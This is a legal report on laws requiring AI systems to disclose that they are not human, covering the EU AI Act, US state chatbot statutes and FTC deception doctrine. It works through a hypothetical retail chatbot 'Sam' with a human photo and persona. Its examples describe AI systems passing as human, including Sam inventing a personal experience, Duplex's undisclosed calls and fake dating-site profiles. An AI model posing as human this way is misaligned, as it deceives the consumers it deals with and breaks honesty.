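# When the law requires an AI to reveal that it is not human

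## What a duty to disclose AI is, and how the rules differ

A duty to disclose AI is a legal obligation to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. It can apply to a chat window on a shop's website, a voice that answers or places phone calls, an AI companion, or a software agent that writes emails and negotiates on someone's behalf. California passed the first such law in 2018. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed sixteen enacted chatbot laws in fifteen US states by late summer 2026. Fourteen of them require telling users of every age that the chatbot is not human. A comparable duty has applied across the European Union since 2 August 2026. The laws require the same basic message but differ on who must give it, to whom, when and in what form, and many of them drop the duty where a reasonable person would realize they are dealing with a machine without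 being told.

### Telling a person and labelling a thing

Lawmakers use the word "transparency" for two different duties. One is interaction disclosure, which means telling a person that they are dealing with an AI. The other is content labelling, which means marking a picture, recording or text as AI-made. This report is about interaction disclosure and discusses labelling only for contrast.

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, puts several disclosure duties in a single article, Article 50, which makes them easy to confuse. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) separate them. A company that builds a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are interacting with an AI. A company that builds an AI that generates images, audio, video or text must put a machine-readable mark in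 its output. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake (a realistic fake of a person, place or event) must tell viewers that it is artificial, and a similar rule covers some text on matters of public interest. Several of these duties can apply to one product, such as a chatbot that also generates images.

A label has to stay with a file and reach everyone who later comes across it, whereas an interaction notice applies to a conversation. The Commission expects the notice at least once at the start of a session, while the person can still decide how to proceed.

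US states draw much the same line between AI-made content and AI that interacts with people. New York requires advertisers to disclose a "synthetic performer", an AI-made figure that viewers would take for a real actor. The law firm DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) compares that law with the disclosure rules of five other states, all of which appear to cover only one-to-one exchanges. California's legislature passed its own synthetic-performer bill in 2026, and Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) point out in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that it also covers audio-only advertisements, which New York's law does not. Neither measure requires interaction disclosure, which concerns an AI that replies to the person using it.

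### From a phone call to a wave of statutes

An early public argument over interaction disclosure came in May 2018, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a conference audience recordings of Duplex, a voice assistant that phones businesses on a user's behalf, calling a hair salon and a restaurant. The voice had human-sounding hesitations, and the staff who answered apparently had no idea that they were talking to software. The audience cheered, but the reaction elsewhere was much worse. *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* (Meyer, 2018) quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called the demonstration "horrifying" and objected both to the missing disclosure and to the "ummm" and "aaah" that Google had added. Within days Google promised a product "with disclosure built-in" and described what it had shown as an early demo.

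Google kept that promise. Scientific American later reported that Duplex opened its calls by introducing itself as the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client. It still used ums and pauses, which showed that a company could disclose that a caller was a machine while making it sound human.

California passed its bot law the same year, a narrow statute aimed chiefly at bots that pose as human to sell something. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, with the disclosure duty to take effect two years later, and Utah also passed a disclosure law in 2024. In 2025 five states (California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah) enacted laws specifically about chatbots, according to *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), an overview from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance. The November edition of the forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation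 Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in a single year. Of the bills the forum was following in March, Democrats had introduced 53 percent and Republicans 46 percent.

The worry behind the laws had also changed. The 2018 debate was about people being fooled on the phone or in a sale. By March 2026 the forum knew of thirteen lawsuits over chatbots, most of them from parents whose children had harmed themselves or tried to. Many of the new statutes therefore deal with companion chatbots, which are AI systems built to sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. Disclosure is only one of their requirements. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found a requirement to disclose that the chatbot is not human in all twelve state laws it compared, along with protocols for users who express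 suicidal thoughts. New York went further on 28 October 2026 with a law that bars companion chatbots from suggesting to a child that they are real people. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the forum, told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that states were moving past basic disclosure to regulate how chatbots work.

California has a separate disclosure law for ordinary customer service. Its governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. The law requires companies to disclose whether a customer service representative is a chatbot, and requires large companies to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes of a request (*Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026). Large businesses also may not represent such a chatbot as human, according to the official digest at CalMatters. The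 law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Faisal, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*, 2026).

### The reasons lawmakers give

The Commission's guidelines give the fullest official list of reasons for requiring disclosure. One is to let people make informed decisions. Someone who knows that an AI is answering can decide whether to act on the answer, how much to reveal, or whether to find a human instead.

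A closely related aim is calibrated trust, or relying on a source about as much as it deserves. The Commission wants people to avoid relying too much on AI systems and to adjust their trust in what those systems produce. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* reports a similar motive among US state lawmakers, who do not want users to misunderstand the limits of the exchange.

Fraud is the most familiar reason to require disclosure. The Commission groups it with impersonation, deception and "manipulation at scale". Software can hold far more conversations in a day than a human con artist can.

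Another concern is dignity, which the Commission lists with personal autonomy and other fundamental rights. Duplex illustrates this because it is hard to say what the restaurant lost by getting a phone call and perhaps a booking. Tufekci objected to the pretence itself, and presumably would have done so even if every table had been paid for in advance.

The four reasons do not always apply together. An honest shop's chatbot poses little risk of fraud, but a customer who mistakes it for a person may still trust it too much or feel foolish after finding out.

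### The five pieces of a rule

Suppose a retailer's website has an AI chat agent called "Sam", shown with a photograph of a smiling person. Sam answers questions about sizes and refunds, recommends products, and never says that it is an AI. Whether the retailer is breaking the law depends on who owes the duty to disclose, what triggers it, what exemptions apply, and what form and timing the notice needs. The rules also differ in what happens after a breach.

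**Who owes the duty.** The EU places the duty of interaction disclosure on an AI system's provider rather than its deployer. A provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the retailer had Sam built and runs it under its own brand, the retailer is the provider and has to design Sam to give the notice. If the retailer rents a finished product that a software firm sells under the firm's name, the software firm owes the duty. That could be odd, since the retailer may well have picked the name and the photograph.

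US state laws usually apply to the business that deals with the customer. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Chatbot laws* that the recent chatbot laws bind the "operator", the organisation that makes the bot available to the public, whichever company's model it uses. The size of the business can also matter. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that California's AB 1609 covers only businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue, so it applies to Sam at a national chain but not at a corner shop.

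**What triggers it.** A trigger is the fact that brings the duty into force. Four are possible, and they would treat Sam very differently:

- If the trigger is the context, as in Maine, where the law covers trade and commerce, the retailer must disclose because Sam serves shoppers and may lead them to think it is human.
- If the trigger is the user's vulnerability, the retailer owes a notice only to shoppers in a protected group, such as children, and most of Sam's conversations go on as before.
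- If the trigger is a direct question, Sam can keep quiet until a shopper asks whether it is a human or an AI.
- If there is no condition at all, every shopper gets the notice, including the ones who had already guessed.

Statutes combine these approaches. Utah requires disclosure in ordinary sales when the shopper asks, but in higher-risk dealings with regulated occupations, such as those involving health, financial or legal services, it requires a prominent notice even if nobody asks. The Commission expects an AI system to disclose that it is AI whenever somebody asks, in addition to giving notice at the start.

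An **exemption** removes a duty that would otherwise apply. The EU rule has one for obviousness, which applies when a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would plainly see that they are dealing with an AI. It has another for systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, such as an undercover AI agent. Sam's retailer could argue obviousness but would have some trouble, because the Commission lists a human profile picture as relevant and says the exemption fails for helpdesk chatbots whose replies users may take for human ones.

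Other exemptions depend on the type of product. Tobey and his co-authors found that every companion-chatbot law in their comparison except Hawaii's exempts business uses or other narrow functions, so most of them probably don't cover Sam. Maine's law doesn't need a separate obviousness clause because it requires disclosure only if the bot may mislead consumers.

**States differ on the form and timing of the notice.** Maine requires a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure but doesn't specify when. New Jersey, whose law covers the sale or advertising of merchandise and real estate, requires it at the start of the interaction. Some states require companion chatbots to repeat the notice. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* describes a notice at the beginning and again every three hours in Washington and Connecticut, or every hour if the user is a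 minor. New York also has the three-hour rule but never requires the notice more than once a day. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that in the United States, recurring notices may raise free-speech questions about compelled speech.

The Commission gives specific examples of wording. It accepts a banner that reads "You are interacting with an AI system" or a greeting in which the chatbot introduces itself as AI. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, and neither is a general statement that services on the website use AI or a technical remark that the system uses LLMs (large language models, the technology behind most current chatbots). Calling Sam an "assistant" is not enough either, because many assistants are human. On the phone, the Commission wants a spoken statement, which a distinctive tone can supplement but not replace.

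One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually satisfy the EU rule. The Commission thinks reminders will probably be necessary in riskier settings, including AI companions, financial or health advice, and complaints handling, which is a fair part of Sam's work. It also warns about "banner blindness", people's tendency to stop seeing notices that appear everywhere. AI agents that act for somebody should disclose whom they are acting for, as well as that they are AI. Duplex's later greeting partly did this by mentioning an unnamed client, years before the guidelines existed.

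In the EU, authorities can fine a company that breaches its disclosure duty up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures. New York's 2025 law on AI companions allows civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Under the law that New York's governor signed in October 2026, a violation can lead to the chatbot being shut down and its data destroyed.

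Some states also let users sue. California's companion-chatbot law requires that the person suffered "injury in fact" from a violation, and Oregon's requires an "ascertainable loss". Both conditions could be hard to meet for someone whose only complaint is that a chatbot passed itself off as human. In Utah, a business faces no penalty for failing to answer when a customer asks whether its AI is human, as long as the AI makes clear at the outset and throughout that it is not.

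Maine treats a breach of its chatbot law as a breach of its Unfair Trade Practices Act, and a plaintiff does not have to prove that the bot misled or injured anyone. Even in states with no AI statute, retailers must obey the general ban on deceptive commercial practices. DLA Piper's lawyers read the federal version of that ban as requiring disclosure wherever a chatbot's presence is both unexpected and material, meaning likely to affect what a consumer decides or does.

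## The deception test in consumer law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and it binds retailers even without an AI statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces it. Section 5 does not define "deceptive," and for decades the meaning had to be worked out from individual decisions. The FTC (1983) summarized those decisions in a letter to Congress known as the Policy Statement on Deception. The Statement predates the web, but according to *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, a legal reference text, the agency still starts from it in later decisions and a number of courts look to it for guidance.

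Under the Statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances about a material point. Sam, the retailer's AI chat agent, could meet or fail to meet any part of this test.

### What the FTC treats as misleading

The FTC first asks whether something the seller said, did or left out is likely to mislead. It doesn't have to find an actual victim. Preston and Richards (1986) point out in *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising* that it doesn't have to prove the seller meant to deceive either. The agency judges the overall impression, so the retailer can't defend Sam by arguing that "Sam" is only a name, that the photograph is only decoration and that nobody typed the word "human".

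The FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, even when the missing information would have helped the buyer. An omission is deceptive when the seller's words or the setting of the sale give buyers a false expectation that the seller does not correct. In *Peacock Buick* (1975), the agency held that a dealer selling late-model used cars had to disclose their earlier use, because some buyers would assume that the cars had not been used in a way that hurt their value. In *Leonard Porter* (1976), it dismissed a complaint against sellers of unmarked craft goods in Alaska. The agency's lawyers had argued that buyers would think Alaska Natives had made the goods by hand, but they had no evidence that buyers assumed this.

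A chat window with no name or picture may or may not be deceptive. Fifteen years ago, most people who opened a support chat probably assumed that a person was typing, so an unlabelled bot would have misled them by silence, as in the used car example. AI now answers so many of these chats that the FTC might well want evidence of what customers assume before condemning silence alone. Sam is an easier case because of the photograph.

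Disclosing the truth late may not protect a seller. The FTC has found violations where a seller used a misleading "door opener" to get a customer's attention, even though the customer learned the truth before paying. In one case, encyclopedia sellers misrepresented why they were first contacting customers. On that reasoning, the retailer could break the law if Sam appeared human throughout a long conversation and disclosed that it was software only at the checkout. Fine print is also a weak defence, since the agency accepts that reasonable people often don't read it.

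### Whose understanding counts

Some people will misunderstand anything, and the FTC does not hold sellers responsible for all of them. Its standard example is Danish pastry. A few customers may believe that bakers in Denmark make all of it, but a bakery in Ohio can go on selling it under that name. (The example comes from a 1963 decision, *Heinz W. Kirchner*, about a swimming aid advertised as "invisible" under clothing.)

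The consumer's belief must be reasonable, but it doesn't have to be the most common one. If an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable people and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it. That presumption could matter a great deal for AI agents with a persona, meaning instructions to play a character. A company that gives its bot a surname, typing delays and a story about its weekend will struggle to argue that customers were unreasonable to think it was human.

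When a company aims a practice at a particular group, or the practice mainly affects one, the FTC judges it from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. Its examples include children, elderly people and the terminally ill, who may be especially open to exaggerated claims of a cure. This approach can also help the seller, since the agency judges a prescription-drug advertisement addressed to doctors by what doctors know. The same chat agent might therefore be deceptive on a website for eight-year-olds but not on one for software engineers, who would probably expect a bot.

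### How many people a practice must mislead

Under a footnote in the Statement, a material practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". The FTC has never fixed a percentage. Preston and Richards reviewed its decisions to see which percentages it had accepted. Judges face much the same problem under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that companies use to sue competitors over false advertising. In *Novartis Consumer Health, Inc. v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck Consumer Pharmaceuticals Co* (2002), a case about a heartburn medicine, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit gathered several of their answers.

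| Case and product | Decided by | Share with the false belief | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rhodes Pharmacal* (1952), arthritis remedy | FTC | 9% | Yes |
| *Benrus Watch* (1964), price tickets on watches | FTC | 14% | Yes |
| *Firestone* (1972), a further claim about tires | FTC | 1.4% | No |
| *Firestone* (1973), "The Safe Tire" | Sixth Circuit | 15.3% | Yes |
| *Bristol-Myers* (1975), antiperspirant residue | FTC | 2–4% | No |
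| *McNeilab* (1980), Lanham Act | New York federal trial court | 23% | Yes |
| *Coca-Cola v. Tropicana* (1982), Lanham Act | Second Circuit | 7.5% | Yes, for an early injunction |
| *Novartis* (2002), Lanham Act | Third Circuit | 15% | Yes, for an early injunction |

In the best-known case, Firestone commissioned a survey of tire buyers to defend its advertising slogan, "The Safe Tire". Most buyers did not read the slogan as an absolute guarantee, but 15.3 percent thought that every Firestone tire was free from any defect, or was safe however the owner used it. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973), the Sixth Circuit used the survey as evidence against the company. The judges found it hard to overturn the FTC's finding of deception if the advertisement had misled "15% (or 10%) of the buying public".

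The FTC today may require a larger share of consumers to be misled than older cases like *Rhodes Pharmacal* suggest. Preston and Richards found that the shares rose gradually over time, with figures between 17 and 38 percent in a 1984 case. Two commissioners who dissented from the 1983 Statement, Michael Pertschuk and Patricia Bailey, suggested that 20 or 25 percent would generally be enough, and that a smaller share might be enough where the deception could cause physical injury or a large financial loss. If the FTC took that approach to hidden bots, it could act against one giving advice on medication when a smaller share of customers was misled than it would need for one giving advice on clothing sizes. On these figures, a practice that misleads under 5 percent of people is probably safe and one that misleads 15 percent is at risk, with much room for argument in between.

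How lawyers calculate the percentage also matters. In *Novartis*, an expert showed 432 people one of two antacid packages. About 30 percent of those who saw "Mylanta Night Time Strength" thought it gave relief all night, compared with fewer than 5 percent of the control group, who saw "Mylanta Extra Strength". The expert subtracted the control figure as "noise", leaving 25 percent. The manufacturer objected that the case was about the product's name, and that some people had relied on the rest of the label. Of the respondents who thought the product gave relief all night, 60 percent had mentioned the name, so the court took 60 percent of the 25 percent and held that the resulting 15 percent was still a substantial portion of the audience. In Sam's case, an equivalent control group would chat with the same bot under a plain AI notice.

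Advertisers once hoped to subtract far more than 5 points. Their trade association paid for a study in which the psychologist Jacob Jacoby and colleagues showed 2,700 shoppers short television clips and asked true-or-false questions about them. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong, for ordinary programmes as well as advertisements. Advertisers argued that if people misunderstand 30 percent of everything, the law should ignore any smaller figure. Preston and Richards reply that this confuses two errors. Miscomprehension means taking a message to say something it didn't, whereas deception leaves a person with a false belief about the product. Someone can read every word from Sam correctly and still believe that Sam is a person.

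Under the Lanham Act, a court can stop a literally false statement without asking whether anybody believed it. A competitor suing over a bot that typed "I am a real person" would therefore not need a consumer survey, although one suing over Sam's photograph probably would.

State courts use similar tests without giving a number. In the California Court of Appeal's *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble Co* (2003), a man sued over television commercials for the painkiller Aleve. The court required him to show that the commercials would probably mislead "a significant portion" of the public, or of the people they were aimed at, even if those viewers behaved sensibly. It declined to judge the commercials by their effect on the least sophisticated viewer, and a possibility that "some few consumers" might misunderstand was not enough. LexBlog's *Class action complaint on bleach cleaner is rejected* (2021)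 reports that a federal court later quoted both phrases in a case about a cleaning product.

### The average consumer in Europe

The EU's imagined buyer comes from a dispute over eggs that a German company, Gut Springenheide, sold as "six-grain". The company enclosed a leaflet praising the hens' diet, although the six cereals made up only 60 percent of the feed. A German court asked whether it should measure what buyers actually expected, by survey if necessary, or apply an objective legal idea of a purchaser. It also asked what percentage of buyers would have to be misled if actual expectations mattered.

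The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) mostly favoured an objective test. Under *Gut Springenheide GmbH and Rudolf Tusky* (1998), a national judge must ask what the seller's wording would lead an average consumer to expect. This consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Judges should usually be able to decide this themselves, but a judge who has particular difficulty may commission a poll or an expert's report as guidance. Each national court decides what percentage of consumers must be misled.

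EU lawmakers also used the average consumer as the standard in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling. They stated in its preamble that the test is not statistical. The average consumer is fairly alert, so a practice that fools only people less careful than average is normally lawful.

Article 5(3) of the Directive makes an exception for a clearly identifiable group of consumers who are particularly vulnerable to a practice or product because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour of that group only, and the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this, the court considers the group's average member instead. The trader doesn't have to be targeting the group, so a company that markets a chatbot to everybody could fall under Article 5(3) if it ought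 to have known that small children would take it for a person and buy things as a result. But Article 5(3) does not list loneliness, and a persona convincing enough to fool most adults does not distort the behaviour of a vulnerable group "only".

Critics have long complained that real people are less rational than the average consumer the law assumes. The complaint reached the CJEU in a case about Compass Banca, a bank that offered customers a personal loan together with an unrelated, optional insurance policy. The Italian consumer authority found that people widely saw the two contracts as a single package. It wanted a seven-day gap between the signatures and fined the bank €4.7 million. An Italian court asked the CJEU whether the definition of the average consumer should now reflect what psychologists know about cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors in judgment.

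*Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou* (Emiliou, 2024), which advised the court in the case, argued that the average consumer had never been a perfectly rational actor, since people like that wouldn't need protecting. The CJEU (2024) agreed in substance, and under its definition of the average consumer national judges may take cognitive biases into account. But the risk of a bias is not enough by itself. The practice must be shown to have been capable, in the particular circumstances, of materially distorting the behaviour of a reasonably observant person. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call this a cautious update with a rather high threshold, and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently.

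The ruling could help a little in cases about hidden bots. People tend to treat a fluent conversation partner as a person, and a consumer authority could now argue that this tendency is a bias the trader exploited. The authority would still need evidence that the bias changed what the average consumer did.

### What people believe and what they ought to notice

Judges in these cases use two different ideas of the reasonable consumer. On a statistical reading, the judge looks at what people actually believe and how many of them believe it. On a normative reading, the judge decides how much care people ought to take and protects those who took it. Suppose a well-run survey finds that 40 percent of shoppers take Sam for a human. On the statistical reading the retailer loses, since 40 percent is far above every figure in the table. On the normative reading it may still win, if the judge thinks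 a shopper paying proper attention would have wondered about an assistant who writes four paragraphs in two seconds at three in the morning.

In Lanham Act cases about implied messages, courts lean heavily towards counting how many consumers were misled. *Implied Claims and Communication Surveys*, a text for lawyers, quotes an appeals court that called the judge's own reaction to an advertisement "at best not determinative and at worst irrelevant". Yet the Third Circuit, which had accepted 15 percent in *Novartis*, relied on the label rather than a survey in a 2011 case about Havana Club rum. The survey suggested that about 18 percent of people thought the rum came from Cuba or had Cuban ingredients. The bottle was clearly labelled "Puerto Rican Rum", and the court held that no reasonable consumer could be misled, whatever the survey showed. Arnold & Porter's *Havana Club defense against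 surveys a new battle* (2012) treats the ruling as a new line of defence for advertisers. This defence would suit a company that gives a plain AI notice which a fifth of its customers miss.

The CJEU's approach is mainly normative. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on Compass Banca, argues that a judge who applies the test is really deciding how much protection consumers should have, and that behavioural data cannot settle that question.

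A normative reading can also favour the buyer, because a judge may decide that buyers shouldn't have to be suspicious. In 1937 the US Supreme Court ruled against an encyclopedia company that had falsely advertised books as free, and wrote that there was "no duty resting upon a citizen to suspect the honesty" of people he does business with. On that view, it hardly matters whether a shopper could have caught Sam out with a few clever questions.

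The FTC's formula combines the two readings. "A significant minority" requires counting people, but the people counted must be "reasonable consumers", and the agency decides who qualifies. It has often done so without asking any consumers. A study that Preston and Richards cite examined 3,337 FTC cases from 1916 to 1973 and found that in 87.2 percent of them the agency had no tangible evidence of deception beyond the advertisements.

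Psychological experiments suggest that ordinary people also combine the two. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, asked people for the average, ideal and reasonable amounts of various things relevant to law. For the delay before a criminal trial, their mean answers were seventeen weeks for the average, seven for the ideal and ten for the reasonable. Their reasonable figure also fell between their average and ideal figures for contract deadlines, lawyers' fees and loan interest rates. Tobia calls reasonableness a "hybrid" of the statistical and the prescriptive. Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, argue that the concept has a shared core across languages and cultures.

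If the pattern holds for attention, a jury would expect a reasonable shopper to be somewhat more alert than real shoppers but much less alert than a perfect one. The share of people who mistake a bot for a human would then be slightly larger than the share a jury would consider reasonably deceived. This is a guess, because the experiments concerned quantities such as weeks and fees, and people may judge differently whether someone should have spotted a machine.

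Work by Jaeger (2021) suggests that the number of users who fail to recognise a bot could matter even to a jury that thinks in normative terms. In four experiments, people judged whether somebody had behaved reasonably. Their answers consistently depended on what they learned about how others behaved, and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. Jurors who hear that half of all users failed to recognise a bot would probably hesitate to call the plaintiff careless. Evidence about detection therefore matters on either reading, but it can decide the case only on the statistical one. Legislators have since used the reasonable person standard in their AI statutes, so the same ambiguity applies to them.

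### Hidden bots on dating sites

The FTC used the deception test against hidden bots years before any legislature passed a law about them. In 2014 it brought a case against JDI Dating, an English company that ran eighteen dating websites. According to the complaint, people who signed up for a free account soon received messages that seemed to come from interested people nearby, and they had to buy a membership to reply. Many of the messages were computer-generated and came from fake profiles, which the company called "Virtual Cupids". A small "VC" symbol marked these profiles, but new users had little reason to notice it or know what it meant. JDI agreed to pay $616,165 and to stop misrepresenting its members. The case also covered subscriptions that renewed without proper consent.

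Two years later the FTC and a group of states settled with the operators of Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, for $1.6 million. Most of the publicity concerned a huge leak of users' data, but the complaint also alleged that the operators had used fake profiles of women to turn men into paying customers.

Both companies settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's argument, but it is a strong one. A dating profile with a photograph and a flirtatious message represents that a person exists. A man who believes this is being reasonable, especially since the company wants him to believe it, and he pays to talk to the woman in the profile. None of this depends on how sophisticated the software is. The FTC could bring the same case against a site whose "members" run on a large language model, and more convincing conversation would make it easier to show that a reasonable user was deceived.

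Sam's retailer is in a different position. Its customers came for boots, and they receive boots.

### When it matters that the seller is human

The FTC treats a hidden fact as material, and injury as likely, if people would probably have chosen differently had they known the truth. It does not need to show that the product was bad or overpriced. Under the similar European test, a misleading practice breaches the Directive only if it is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

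The retailer's most natural defence, that Sam's advice is as good as a human's, probably wouldn't work. *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1965, concerned a television commercial that appeared to show a shaving cream softening sandpaper so well that a razor could shave it. The film-makers had actually used plexiglass covered with sand. The Court held that the undisclosed mock-up was a material deception, because viewers thought they were seeing proof with their own eyes. It was enough that the seller had misrepresented a fact that helped to persuade people to buy. The justices relied partly on an earlier ruling against companies that called themselves millers but only blended other firms' flour. The flour was fine, but some buyers preferred to deal with a real miller, and the law protected that preference.

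The FTC does not ask whether consumers' preferences are sensible. The Statement quotes a standard legal commentary on the many "more-or-less sentimental considerations" that matter to ordinary people. A customer who simply likes dealing with people could therefore have a legally relevant reason to care whether Sam is human. The FTC would need evidence that enough customers share that preference and would act on it.

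For some products, the agency could skip that step because it presumes that a product's central characteristics are material, as are facts that significantly involve health or safety. Human company is central to a dating site, a paid chat line, or a counselling service that advertises human counsellors. If a tutoring company charges $60 an hour for a person and $10 for software, the price difference is also a good sign that customers care which one they get. The agency also presumes that express claims are material, as are implied claims that the seller meant to make. A retailer that deliberately gave Sam a human face to raise sales would therefore have trouble arguing that the face made no difference.

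A bot's statements can also make it material whether the bot is human. If Sam tells a shopper that "I wore these on a trek last year and my feet stayed dry", the supposed experience is evidence about the boots, much like the shaved sandpaper, and only a human could have had it. That sentence would expose the retailer to liability even if the boots were waterproof, and possibly even if the shopper half suspected that Sam was a machine.

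In the ordinary case, Sam looks up a delivery date or explains the refund policy. The answer is either right or wrong, and its source seems unlikely to affect anybody's decision. The FTC would have to prove materiality with evidence such as a reliable survey or credible testimony. The most direct proof would be an experiment in which some shoppers learn that they are dealing with an AI, others don't, and the first group buys less. Even with that evidence, the agency might not bring a case. Its policy is to think carefully before bringing deception cases over cheap, frequently bought goods that customers can easily judge for themselves, because a seller who wants repeat business has little reason to mislead them.

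## How disclosure laws use the reasonable-person test

Legislators borrowed the reasonable-person test in AI disclosure statutes from deception law, but they apply it in two ways. In Maine and California, a company must give notice only if its bot could mislead a reasonable person. In the EU, and under a clause that Colorado passed in 2024, a company must give notice unless a reasonable person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. Under either test, notice is required for a bot that claims to have children but not for an oven that answers questions about roasting times. For the many bots in between, notice may be required under one test but not the other.

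### Duties that depend on deception

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) prohibits using a chatbot or other computer technology to trade with consumers in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" about whether they are dealing with a human, unless the consumer gets a clear and conspicuous notice that they are not. The law defines a chatbot as any program that simulates human conversation through text or sound, so the rule covers phone calls as well as chat windows.

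The duty depends on how a business uses the software. A shop might need to add a notice if it gives a model a woman's name and photograph, but not if it gives the same model a robot icon. A retailer can comply by changing how the bot looks instead of adding a notice. The word "may" in Maine's law also sets a lower bar, at least on its face, than the FTC's "likely to mislead". A judge could apply that lower bar or decide that the legislators meant the ordinary deception test.

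SB 243, California's companion-chatbot law, has applied since 1 January 2026 and has a similar trigger. If a reasonable person talking to a companion chatbot would be misled into thinking it human, the operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is artificially generated. "Would be misled" is harder to prove than "may mislead". Tobey and colleagues count California among the twelve states whose companion-bot laws require disclosure, which is right, but for adult users the California duty has this condition attached. (For users the operator knows to be minors, the notice is due anyway.)

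The condition is an odd fit for companion apps, because a person who downloads an app advertised as an AI companion already knows it is an AI. The operator could argue that it owes adult customers no notice, however attached they become. The condition seems more likely to matter when a companion bot appears somewhere people expect to meet humans, such as a social network.

### Duties with an exemption for the obvious

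Under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, providers must ensure people are told that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to the average consumer. EU courts use the same standard in cases about misleading selling.

According to the European Commission, the disclosure duty in Article 50(1) covers interactions as short as a single question and answer, including ones the AI starts. A human agent who uses AI to help draft replies does not trigger the duty, because the customer is still dealing with the agent. But a company can't avoid the duty merely by having a human available to step in. If a service mixes AI replies with human ones, the AI replies need disclosure unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them. So if a retailer has two employees glance at Sam's conversations from time to time, Sam is still an AI system that interacts directly with shoppers.

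The Commission also expects disclosure by default when a provider can't predict whether its AI will deal with a person or a machine. For example, an agent that makes bookings may reach a receptionist or another computer, so its provider should build and instruct it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to reach a person. However, a team that builds a talking AI solely to study whether people can distinguish it from a human does not have to tell the participants that it is an AI.

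The EU and Maine rules also differ in that Maine's concerns whether consumers think they are engaging with a human, while the EU's concerns whether people know they are interacting with an AI. A shopper who takes Sam for an old-fashioned scripted menu has no false belief for Maine's law to correct, but still does not know what the EU rule requires them to know. The same is true of someone who mistakes a robotic cat for a real one.

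### What happened to Colorado's exemption

Colorado's SB 24-205, a broad AI law passed in 2024, contained the closest American equivalent. *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 6-1-1704* (2026) required companies that make an AI system available to consumers to ensure that each consumer learns they are interacting with an AI. The duty did not apply where this "would be obvious to a reasonable person". It was to take effect on 30 June 2026.

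The AI developer xAI challenged the Colorado law on constitutional grounds, and the US Department of Justice joined the case in support of xAI. On 27 April 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* reports. In May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which repeals the whole part of the code that contained the disclosure duty and its exemption for obvious AIs. The new text has no general duty to identify an AI, and therefore no such exemption.

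Whether the old clause ever took effect is unclear. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote that the 2024 act "will not take effect". But apart from some provisions mainly about rulemaking, the repeal takes effect only on 1 January 2027, six months after the old duty's start date. Read literally, the clause has been in effect since the summer and has a few weeks left. This hardly matters in practice because, according to the trade publication LawFuel, the attorney general does not intend to enforce either the old law or its successor until the state has finished writing its rules, and the pause in the xAI case covers both.

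The replacement requires a notice when software materially influences a decision about things like jobs, loans, housing or insurance. A bot that sells boots would not ordinarily do this. The replacement also exempts tools that only answer questions or make recommendations in ordinary language, as long as nobody intends them for those decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids using them that way.

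Colorado passed a separate chatbot law in the same session. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) requires operators of publicly available conversational AI to tell users, from 1 January 2027, that the service is AI. The version that the House amended in April, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), required this disclosure with no reasonable-person condition and did not cover bots designed mainly for shopping, ordering, returns or customer service. Tobey and colleagues, writing after the governor signed the act, likewise describe an exception for business uses.

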